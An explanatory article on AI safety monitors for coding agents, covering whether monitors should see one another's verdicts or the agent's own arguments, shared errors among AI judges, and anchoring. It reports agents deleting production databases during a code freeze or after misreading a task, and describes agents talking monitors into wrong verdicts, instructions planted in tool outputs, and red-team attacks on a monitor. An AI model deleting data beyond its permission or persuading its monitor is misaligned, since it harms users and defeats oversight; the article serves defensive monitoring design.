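# Should AI safety monitors see each other's judgments or the monitored model's arguments?

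## Monitors, the models they watch, and what each can be shown

In AI monitoring, people or other AI systems check what an AI system does so that they can stop harmful actions or catch bad outputs. Monitoring matters most for agents, which are language models that run commands, edit files and call other services with little human involvement. Any single monitor makes mistakes, so developers often use several. They then have to decide whether each monitor sees the others' judgments, and whether it sees the monitored system's arguments defending its actions.

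Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy a software project. The agent finds a database with "old" in its name, concludes that nothing uses it, and proposes a command to delete it. The database might be a leftover, or it might hold paying customers' orders. Before the command runs, three monitors, A, B and C, must each allow it or block it.

Agents have made this mistake in practice. In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with the backups. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent had misread a routine task, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* traces the loss to a single API call to the company's cloud provider. The previous July, Fortune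 (2025) reported that an agent from Replit had wiped a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes.

### Verdicts, misses and false alarms

A *monitor* is a model or person that decides whether another model's action or output is acceptable. (For evaluation in general, such as grading essays, the usual word is *judge*.) The *monitored model* is the system under review, here the coding agent. A *verdict* is the decision or score without the evidence and reasons behind it. Monitor A's verdict is a *miss* if A allows the deletion and customers lose their orders, and a *false alarm* if A blocks the deletion of a database that nobody needs.

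Missed dangers and false alarms trade off against each other. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for the monitor that allows or blocks actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A fast first stage, instructed to err on the side of blocking, missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower second stage then reasons about the flagged actions. Together, the two stages cut false alarms to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. The miss rates are rough because Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test on, compared with 10,000 ordinary ones. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, it might treat a request to clean up as permission for a drastic step the user never named, which resembles the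 database case.

Human monitors can do much worse than automated ones. In a test reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked through coding sessions in which one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and the automated monitor blocked 89% of them. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, which probably made them careless. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but Anthropic takes this rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

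### Four kinds of information

Whoever designs the review can show monitor A several kinds of information. Raw evidence includes the developer's request, the command itself, the log of the agent's earlier commands, and facts about the environment, such as when anything last wrote to the database. Other monitors' verdicts show only that B blocked the command and C allowed it, which gives A nothing to check. Other monitors' reasons can include checkable claims. If B writes that a billing job used the database last night, A can check this and may learn a fact it had overlooked.

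The monitored model's own words come in two forms, its *chain of thought* and its *justifications*. A chain of thought is the text in which the model works through a problem before it acts or answers. A justification is text that the model writes to persuade the monitor.

Developers disagree about whether monitors should read any of this text. Anthropic strips out the agent's prose and tool outputs, so the monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands. It removes the prose because an agent could write "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier" and talk the monitor into a wrong verdict. It removes the tool outputs because an outsider can plant instructions in a file or web page that the agent reads. In Anthropic's tests, adding the prose and tool outputs made the monitor worse on a set of overeager actions. Showing it only the commands gave the fewest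 misses, but the monitor then blocked things the user had plainly asked for. With the mix Anthropic chose, however, the monitor cannot tell whether an agent that names a particular job to cancel looked the name up or invented it.

OpenAI, by contrast, lets the monitor for its internal coding agents read the full conversation, including chains of thought, tool calls and tool outputs, according to IT Brief UK. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring chains of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability* cautions that the chain of thought is only part of a model's computation, so it may misrepresent the underlying reasoning.

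The two policies suit different kinds of agent. Anthropic tuned its monitor for agents that overstep while trying to help, and such an agent will sincerely argue for its actions in what it writes. A chain of thought is most useful against an agent whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals a bad intention. Anthropic describes the two kinds of monitoring as complementary.

Showing a monitor more raw evidence may help it catch more attacks. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the Claude Code monitor, Anthropic gave the monitor more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. The monitor's miss rate on Apollo's synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic added new rules on handling data at the same time, so the extra facts may not account for the whole gain.

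Showing AI judges someone else's arguments seems fairly safe when they can also see the evidence. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) describes a test in which AI judges read a lawyer's brief containing a planted error and also had the correct record of the case. They adopted the error in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), and three of the eight models accounted for 81 of the 111. Some judges may have remembered the case from training instead of checking the record, so the result is better evidence of how often the error got through than of how carefully the judges checked.

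### Ways to arrange a review

Most reviews follow one of five basic patterns, or mix them.

| Arrangement | How it runs in the database case | What a monitor sees besides raw evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel panel | A, B and C judge separately, and a fixed rule such as a majority vote combines their verdicts | Nothing |
| Chain of reviewers | A judges, then B, then C | Earlier verdicts, and perhaps reasons, if the designer passes them on |
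| Discussion | All three judge, read one another, and judge again | Verdicts and reasons |
| One advocate (*consultancy*) | One model, perhaps the agent itself, argues for a single answer | One side's argument |
| Opposed advocates (*debate*) | One model argues for the deletion and another may argue against it | Arguments from both sides |

The order in which monitors run and whether later ones see earlier verdicts are separate design choices. The Claude Code monitor runs in stages, but its second stage reads the same material as the first, with only the closing instruction changed. The first stage outputs a single word without reasoning, so it has no argument to pass to the second.

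### Why free information should not hurt an ideal judge

In theory, the more monitor A sees, the better. The statistician David Blackwell and the mathematician I. J. Good each proved a version of this.

Good's version, from a three-page note of 1967, concerns someone who can make a free observation before choosing what to do. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and its history. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct relative to their evidence. Good answered in terms of decisions. (Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage had all reached similar results earlier.) Write $P(H_i)$ for the probability of hypothesis $i$, $P(E_k \mid H_i)$ for the probability of observation $k$ if that hypothesis is true, and $u_{ij}$ for the value of act $j$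 under it. Then

$$\sum_k \max_j \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij} \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k \sum_i P(H_i)P(E_k \mid H_i)\,u_{ij}.$$

The left side is the expected value of looking first and then choosing the best act for each possible observation. The right side is the expected value of choosing one act now, without looking. Someone who looks can still choose that same act whatever they see, so looking cannot have a lower expected value. It has a higher expected value if some possible observation would change the choice for the better.

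Suppose monitor A estimates a 20% chance that the database is in use. Blocking is worth 0, allowing a harmless deletion is worth 1, and allowing a harmful one is worth −9. Allowing the deletion outright has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so A blocks and gets 0.

Now A also sees B's verdict, with no penalty for doing so. If B allows 90% of harmless deletions and 5% of harmful ones, A can copy B and expect 0.72 − 0.09 = 0.63. If B is right only 60% of the time on both harmless and harmful deletions, copying B would be worth 0.48 − 0.72 = −0.24. An ideal A would then ignore B, keep blocking, and still get 0.

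Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, defined one source of information as more informative than another if a decision-maker using the first can achieve any level of risk achievable with the second, whatever the decision. Blackwell showed that this holds whenever adding random noise to the first source would reproduce the second. The converse also holds when the world has only two possible states, such as "harmful" and "harmless". Every decision-maker who updates by the rules of probability does at least as well with the more informative signal (QuantEcon, *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments*).

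If monitor B has read the same log as monitor A and has no information that A lacks, B's verdict adds only noise to what is in the log, and an ideal A would gain nothing from seeing it. Real monitors can gain from each other's verdicts because they have different evidence or background knowledge, or because each misses some of what its evidence implies.

The guarantee also rests on assumptions, which Ahmed and Salow spell out in *Don't Look Now*. Making the observation must not itself leave the chooser worse off or change the facts on which the choice depends. The chooser must update by the rules of probability and know in advance that they will. Even then, the guarantee holds only in expectation, since reliable evidence can still mislead in a particular case.

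Ahmed and Salow argue that it can fail for a careful reasoner too, if observation is imprecise. In their example, the hand of an unmarked clock points at one of 60 positions, and an observer can read it only to within one step. If the hand is at 52, a glance leaves 51, 52 and 53 as possibilities, and two of those three are odd. A glance therefore favours "odd" when the number is even and "even" when it is odd, so anyone who bets on the glance loses. The argument requires that people cannot always tell what their evidence is, which some philosophers deny.

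### Three ways real monitoring departs from the ideal

For working monitors, the problem is usually more mundane. Monitor A may give the wrong weight to what it sees. In Reitich (2026), *Correction and Corruption*, a language model choosing among four candidate answers to school mathematics problems picked the one at the top of the list 79% of the time. Reitich then shuffled the candidates, so that their order carried no information and an ideal reader would have ignored it. The model still picked the top one 67.5% of the time, where chance would give 25%.

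A different problem arises when the source chooses its words to persuade the reader. Good's proof assumes that the reader knows how likely each observation is under each hypothesis. Suppose an agent has learned that "nobody has used this since March" gets deletions approved. It may then write that sentence about as often when it is false as when it is true, and a monitor that still treats it as a report of fact is using the wrong probabilities. An ideal reader would discount the sentence, but persuasion works on readers who discount it too little.

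Whoever combines the verdicts can also make a mistake by counting one piece of evidence more than once. If each monitor is right 80% of the time and the odds of harm start out even, one "block" verdict moves the odds to 4 to 1. Three independent blocks move them to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1. But if all three monitors blocked because of the same misleading line in the log, the odds should still be only 4 to 1.

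AI judges do tend to make the same mistakes, which is known as error correlation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", cheaper systems for scoring texts against a list of criteria. On 84 cases where one decision model was confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. Their general scoring habits would have predicted about 50%.

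### Counting corrections and corruptions

Since real monitors break the theorem's assumptions, someone has to measure what sharing does to them. Judging is *blind* when the judge sees no other verdicts and no arguments about the case, and *informed* when it does see them. Let monitor A judge 100 proposed deletions blind, and then judge the same 100 again with B's verdicts in view. The *correction rate*, $c$, is the share of A's wrong verdicts that the new information puts right. The *corruption rate*, $h$, is the share of A's right verdicts that it makes wrong. If A's blind accuracy is $a$, exposure changes it by

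$$(1-a)c - ah.$$

If $a = 0.8$, $c = 0.3$ and $h = 0.1$, A gets 80 out of 100 cases right when judging blind. Exposure corrects 6 of the 20 wrong verdicts and corrupts 8 of the 80 right ones, leaving A with 78 right. A does worse even though exposure corrects wrong verdicts at three times the rate at which it corrupts right ones, because A starts with four times as many right verdicts as wrong ones. Exposure helps a judge with this accuracy only if $c$ exceeds $4h$.

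In general, exposure helps only if $c$ exceeds $h$ multiplied by $a/(1-a)$. Reitich points out that this multiplier is 3 for a judge with 75% accuracy and 19 for one with 95%. At 95%, no correction rate can make up for a corruption rate above 1 in 19. Reitich notes that Liu and Meng independently derived the same identity in 2026. Equivalently, exposure helps a judge only if its blind accuracy is below $c/(c+h)$. With the rates in the example, that threshold is 75%, so the same exposure would help a weak monitor and harm a strong one.

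Seeing another model's solution corrects some answers and corrupts others, at rates that vary a great deal. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by another model, Mistral, for each of 500 arithmetic problems. Llama had solved 419 of them correctly on its own. Mistral's solutions corrected 32 of Llama's 81 wrong answers but corrupted 114 of its right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Mistral was shown Llama's solutions instead, they corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and corrupted 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

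*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports more favorable rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under two procedures for revising its own answers. Under the first, the model corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers and made 7.5% of its right answers wrong, which puts the break-even accuracy at about 84%. Under the second, the rates were 47.1% and 4.5%, which puts it at about 91%. These rates come from question answering, and a safety monitor's could be quite different.

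The rates also depend on what the judge reads. In another of Reitich's tests, Llama revised 357 programs that already worked. It broke 28 of them when it saw only its own program, and 100 when it also saw material from Mistral. The test left out programs that had failed, so it doesn't show whether the same material would have helped Llama fix any.

Measuring $c$ and $h$ requires testing the same judge on the same cases before and after, with one standard of correctness. Accuracy totals are not enough, because different numbers of corrections and corruptions can produce the same totals. Reitich uses the example of GPT-4, which Huang and colleagues found dropped from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. That drop could reflect 8 corruptions and no corrections, or 17 corruptions and 9 corrections.

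Accuracy also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so it helps to do the calculation separately for harmful and harmless actions. The same method applies to any second step in a review, including the second stage of the Claude Code monitor. That stage can only turn a block into an allow, so it can only fix mistakes on harmless actions and only add them on dangerous ones. Anthropic's figures imply that it corrects about 95% of the first stage's false alarms but also allows about 11% of the dangerous actions that the first stage rightly blocked. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, the second stage does more harm than good only when a miss is more than roughly 780 times as bad as a false alarm, which could easily be true of deleting a customer database.

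## What separate judgments are worth when the judges share errors

The main argument for separating the monitors in a parallel panel is that judges working separately make different mistakes, which a vote can outweigh. Separation is therefore worth less the more often the judges make the same mistakes anyway.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the ideal case in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges, $k$, each choose between two verdicts. Each is right with probability $p$, and their errors are independent, so learning that one judge is wrong about a case gives no information about the others. The chance that the majority is right is

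$$P = \sum_{j=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{j} p^{j}(1-p)^{k-j}.$$

Each term is the chance that exactly $j$ judges are right. With nine judges who are each right 70% of the time, the terms for five, six, seven, eight and nine right verdicts are 17.2%, 26.7%, 26.7%, 15.6% and 4.0%. These add up to about a 90% chance that the majority is right. With three such judges, the chance would be 78%, and it would approach 100% as the panel grew.

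When each monitor catches less than half of harmful actions, the theorem works in reverse, and a majority vote catches fewer than a single monitor does. If nine independent monitors each catch 40% of harmful actions, a majority vote catches only 27%. A monitor can easily miss most harmful actions and still be right about most actions overall, because most actions are harmless.

### The effective number of judges

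We can measure how far real judges depart from independence by marking each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, then computing the correlation, $\varphi$, between two judges' marks across many cases. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges are wrong on exactly the same cases. If monitors A and B are each wrong on 20 of 100 cases, they will both be wrong on about 4 cases when $\varphi = 0$, about 10 when $\varphi = 0.39$, and all 20 when $\varphi = 1$.

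The effective number of judges translates the average $\varphi$ across all pairs into a head count. If each judge's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the average error of $k$ judges has variance $\frac{\sigma^2}{k}[1+(k-1)\varphi]$. For $n$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi} = \frac{1}{\varphi + (1-\varphi)/k}.$$

In the second form, adding judges shrinks only the term $(1-\varphi)/k$. So when $\varphi$ is positive, the effective number of judges can approach $1/\varphi$ but never exceed it. For example, at a correlation of 0.25, a thousand judges are worth less than four independent ones.

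Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) caution in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that this number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Predicting that requires a further assumption about how errors cluster. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) both use the beta-binomial model, in which the judges' chance of being right varies from case to case. Under that model, nine judges who are each right 70% of the time, with a correlation of 0.39, produce a correct majority about 74% of the time, compared with 90% if their errors were independent.

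### Nine models worth about two judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek). Each model judged 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two datasets, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, they chose between two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct. The models never saw one another's answers.

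On the main dataset the average correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent judges. Five models were already worth 1.96, and no number of similar models would be worth more than about 2.6. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli also simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent errors. Their majority was right about 94% of the time, so shared errors lowered the panel's accuracy by 22 percentage points. On the other two datasets, shared errors lowered accuracy by 14.0 and 7.6 points, and the panel did worse than its best member (77.7% against 84.2%, and 88.7% against 91.2%).

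Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they would have been from independent judges. The nine models all agreed on 319 items in the main dataset and were wrong on 9.1% of them. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02% of the items they agreed on.

Kohli found that item difficulty explained little of the models' tendency to err together. Sorting the items by how much the human annotators disagreed about them accounted for only 7% of the shortfall on the main dataset, or 13.5% with a finer sorting. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

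More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. Giving more accurate models more weight raised accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of agreement alone, lowered it to 70.7%. Across these datasets and a fourth task, neither method closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A third method, which used the correlations between judges to set the weights, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but made the panel worse on another.

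Kohli estimates that panels of human annotators were worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same items. The estimate draws ten labels per item from the pool of a hundred and treats the annotators as interchangeable. It is probably too high, because the correct answer was defined as the one most of these same annotators gave, which limits how often they could all be counted wrong together.

### How far the result generalises

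*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) had already found shared errors on a much larger scale. It compared 349 models on one set of multiple-choice answers, 71 on another, and 20 on ratings of how well résumés fitted jobs. When two of the 71 models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among the 349, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Two monitors that can only allow or block an action always give the same answer when both are wrong, so the important question for monitors is how often they err on the same actions, which $\varphi$ measures.

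Several studies from the summer and autumn of 2026 computed the effective number for other panels. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 models on the three tasks Kohli used. Hossain and colleagues tested judges that pick the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers judges of product labels for online shops, and Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, covers judges of code.

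| Study | Panel | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 models | 0.43–0.49 (implied) | 2.0–2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Shu | 7 models | 0.28 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 small open models, 2 prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

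The three models in the last row matter most for anyone who plans to use the best available models as monitors. They come from different companies and were right 91 to 93% of the time, but pairs of them made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

The count depends on the measure. When Li and colleagues compared the spread of the models' labels with the spread of people's labels, instead of marking each label right or wrong, the same 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 6.5 people.

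Faults in the answer key can also look like shared errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes questions on which nearly all of 37 models chose the same "wrong" answer because the test was flawed. Such faults probably account for little of the correlation in the table. When Hossain and colleagues reversed between 1% and 10% of their reference labels, the measured correlation went only from 0.208 to 0.226.

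Researchers disagree more about whether a panel is worth having. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% and the best single model scored 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points. But the *SynthAVE* panel outperformed every one of its members, despite being equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the members of mixed committees make different enough errors for the committees to be useful in practice.

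Part of this disagreement comes from what the panels are compared with. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that three-judge panels are less biased than the average single judge. Beating the average member is much easier than beating the best one, particularly when one judge is far better than the others and they can outvote it. But developers can't identify the best judge without cases whose right answers are known, so a panel still protects them from relying on a bad judge by accident.

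The value of separate judgments also depends on the kind of error. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) looks at safety judges that change their verdict on a clear case without good reason. For every pair of judges, both changed their verdict in less than a fifth of the cases where at least one did. A vote should remove many of these errors, since judges mostly don't share them.

### Majority, average score, or any objection

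The rule that combines the verdicts decides which errors get through. Suppose monitors A and B each miss 20% of harmful actions, and the developer blocks an action if either objects. A harmful action then gets through only if both miss it. If each misses a share $m$, the chance of that is

$$m^2 + \varphi\, m(1-m).$$

If two monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, the chance that both miss the same harmful action is 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the chance is 0.04 + 0.39 × 0.16, or about 10%. The table also assumes that each monitor raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless actions.

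| Rule | Misses if independent | Misses at 0.39 | False alarms if independent | False alarms at 0.39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor alone | 20% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Block if either objects | 4% | 10.2% | 9.8% | 7.9% |
| Block only if both object | 36% | 29.8% | 0.3% | 2.1% |

When an objection from either monitor is enough to stop an action, shared errors let through two and a half times as many harmful actions as independent errors would. They also reduce false alarms a little, because the monitors object to more of the same harmless actions. The correlation between the monitors' errors may differ between harmful and harmless actions, so a developer would need to measure it separately for each.

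With three or more monitors, the average correlation is no longer enough to calculate how often all of them miss. If three monitors each miss 20% of harmful actions, with a correlation of 0.39 between every pair, the share that all three miss could be anywhere from 0.5% to 10.2%, depending on how their misses overlap. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found more joint failures than pairwise correlations predicted. All 67 models in the study failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with a predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, but it gives some reason to measure joint failures directly instead of inferring them from pairs.

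A majority vote falls between the strict and lenient rules. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), which classifies speakers in recordings of council meetings, compared all three. The lenient rule, which accepted a label if either of two classifiers proposed it, found the most true cases. The strict rule, which required both, gave the fewest false positives, and a majority vote of three gave the best balance.

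Majority voting can be a poor choice for safety monitoring because AI judges tend to approve too much. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) describes a panel of 14 AI judges whose majority caught only 19.2% of bad outputs. The jury theorem works in reverse here because most of the judges were more likely than not to approve a bad output. Rejecting any output with at least four objections raised the catch rate to only 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of good outputs.

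Averaging the monitors' scores keeps information that a vote throws away, such as whether a monitor is nearly certain or only slightly worried. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show what averaging can and can't fix. They divide each judge's scoring error into a part $c$ that all the judges share and a part $u$ of its own. If these parts are independent, the error of the average over $J$ judges has variance

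$$\mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}.$$

Adding judges shrinks only the second term. Disagreement among the judges also depends only on $u$, so a panel can agree closely while making a large shared error. Afrin and Shihab prove that nobody can detect such an error from the judges' scores without an outside check or further assumptions. *JuryProbe* (2026) checks a panel's approvals against evidence when the judges tend to miss the same false claims.

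### What hiding verdicts can protect

All the correlations above come from judges who could not see each other's verdicts. The models in Kohli's panel still shared errors, presumably because they had learned from similar data by similar methods. In the database case, A, B and C might each see the word "old" in the name, conclude that nobody uses the database, and allow the deletion. Hiding their verdicts from one another would not prevent this.

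Hiding verdicts can only preserve the independence that monitors already have. Sharing verdicts may reduce it, for example by anchoring one monitor on another's score. In the worst case, every monitor copies the first, and the panel is worth one judge. Nine independent monitors would then lose the equivalent of eight judges, Kohli's nine models would lose about 1.2, and the three frontier models in Hossain and colleagues' test would lose about 0.4. A developer therefore gains more from keeping monitors apart when the panel is more diverse. For a panel of similar frontier models, finding a different kind of judge probably matters more than hiding the verdicts.

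### Where real diversity might come from

The evidence is mixed on whether using models from different companies makes judges' errors less alike. In *SynthAVE*, judges from the same family had an error correlation of 0.53, against 0.34 for judges from different families. In Kohli's panel the difference was much smaller (0.44 against 0.39), and the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) found that lineage did not predict which models would err together. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Google model and a large Alibaba model made more similar errors than two Alibaba models of different sizes. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that among monitors of equal skill, combining different lineages did not improve detection,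 and that panels gained less as their members got better.

Mixing strong and weak models produces more independent errors, at some risk to accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open models. Adding five small models to six frontier models raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. On a general test of response quality, the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, which beat the six frontier models (90.0%) but not the best three-model panel (93.3%). On a safety dataset where the frontier models did much worse, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

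Weak judges help only if their disagreements are informative. A judge that guessed at random would be perfectly independent but useless. Li and colleagues show that careful selection can make a panel more diverse without making it less accurate. They started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two accurate but redundant members with less accurate models. The panels' accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, and diversity, by the study's measure, rose by 25 to 56%.

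Giving judges different instructions seems to help less than using different models. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, judges with the same style of prompt were no more correlated than judges with different styles. In *SynthAVE*, a new prompt added little to the panel compared with a model from a new family.

Giving judges different evidence looks more promising. The three classifiers in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* ran on the same model but received different inputs, and 24% to 30% of each one's errors were unique to it. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, better than any of them alone. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that payment monitors reading different records tended to fail separately. Requiring approval from at least two monitors that read different records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best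 equally safe vote-counting rule blocked 7.4%. In the database case, A could read the agent's log, B the database's recent connections, and C the billing system's configuration.

A check that involves no judgment can help even when the effective number barely changes. Shu replaced one of seven AI judges of computer code with the result of running a few tests on the code. The effective number went from 2.61 to 2.57, but accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%. The whole gain came from the 16% of cases where the judges had split four to three, because changing one vote cannot overturn a larger majority. The tests had an advantage because they were part of the full set that defined the right answer. By themselves they were right 87.6% of the time, more often than the panel that included them.

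Human judges probably differ from AI judges more than AI judges differ from one another, but their independence helps little if they aren't paying attention. The testers in Anthropic's experiment blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If nine such people erred independently, a majority vote would block fewer than 1% of dangerous commands, while letting any one of them block a command would stop about 73%.

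## How an earlier rating changes the next judge's rating

Suppose monitor A gives the database deletion a low safety score, and monitor B sees that score before giving its own. If B then scores the deletion lower than it otherwise would have, A's score may have given B useful information, or B may be *anchoring*. Anchoring happens when a number or label seen earlier pulls the next judgment toward it, and it can occur even when the number carries no information.

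In the classic demonstration, from the 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel landed on 10 and 45% when it landed on 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

### A failing score lowers the next one

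Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether an earlier score affects the score an AI judge gives. Eight models each graded the same 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. There were five summaries, five code reviews, five pieces of creative writing and five answers to factual questions. Another model wrote them to be competent but not exceptional.

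Each judge graded every text under three conditions. In the first, it saw only the task, the text and the grading criteria. In the second, it also read that the text was a revision. In the third, it also read which attempt this was and a "prior score". This score was really a random number between 0 and 3.99, but the judge had no way of knowing that. The range included only failing scores, to match a workflow that sends only failed work back for another try.

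The experiment produced 185,271 valid ratings. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in share of texts passed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
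| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The last two models' ratings barely changed, and their changes in passes could easily be chance. Size doesn't explain the differences, since the smallest Llama model's ratings changed most and the middle one's changed least. The result is less general than the huge number of ratings makes it look, because each judge graded the same 20 texts repeatedly. With a different selection of similar texts, Claude's average shift could plausibly be anywhere from −0.25 to −1.14.

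The effect was much weaker on code reviews, where scores fell by 0.05 on average, than on the other three kinds of text, where they fell by 0.28 to 0.34. The code review result comes from five texts, and the models varied more on code reviews than on the other kinds, so it is weak evidence that earlier ratings would affect monitors of coding agents less.

### A score's presence and its value

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested how a prior score affects GPT-4.1's rating of one piece of creative writing. The model's average score was 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when it read that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when it also saw a prior score. The probability that its score began with a 4 instead of a 5 rose from 7% to nearly 100%. Prior scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9 had almost the same effect, although a 1.0 should lower the rating more than a 3.9 if the model treats the prior score as evidence.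 Seeing any failing score seemed to be enough to lower the model's rating below the top mark.

This evidence is limited. The researchers chose that text because the effect was strong there. Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker version of the same pattern on its own test, and the two larger Llama models showed no clear response. The value of the prior score did matter on a different text, a summary, where GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point of prior score. The third condition also added an attempt number, which may account for some of the shift.

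The experiment used only failing prior scores, so it did not test the effect of high ones. High scores are more worrying for a safety monitor, because they could lead it to allow something it would otherwise block.

### A wrong label in view

A second experiment used 441 real cases from a company's system for checking messaging campaigns. People had labelled each case compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older AI classifier had labelled 222 of them wrongly and 219 correctly. GPT-4.1 then judged all the cases.

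The classifier mislabeled 222 cases. GPT-4.1 labeled 48 of these correctly (21.6%) when it couldn't see the classifier's label, but only 25 (11.3%) when it could. Seeing the label also raised the share of cases where GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong label as the classifier, from 66% to 82%.

Kapetanovic and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 a made-up wrong label on each of the 219 cases that the classifier had got right. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these cases correctly without seeing a label. It switched to the wrong label on 17 of those 167, which lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

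The visible label was wrong in every case, so the experiment measures how much harm a wrong label does. It doesn't measure whether showing all of the classifier's labels, right and wrong, would help on balance.

### Reasoning and warnings as remedies

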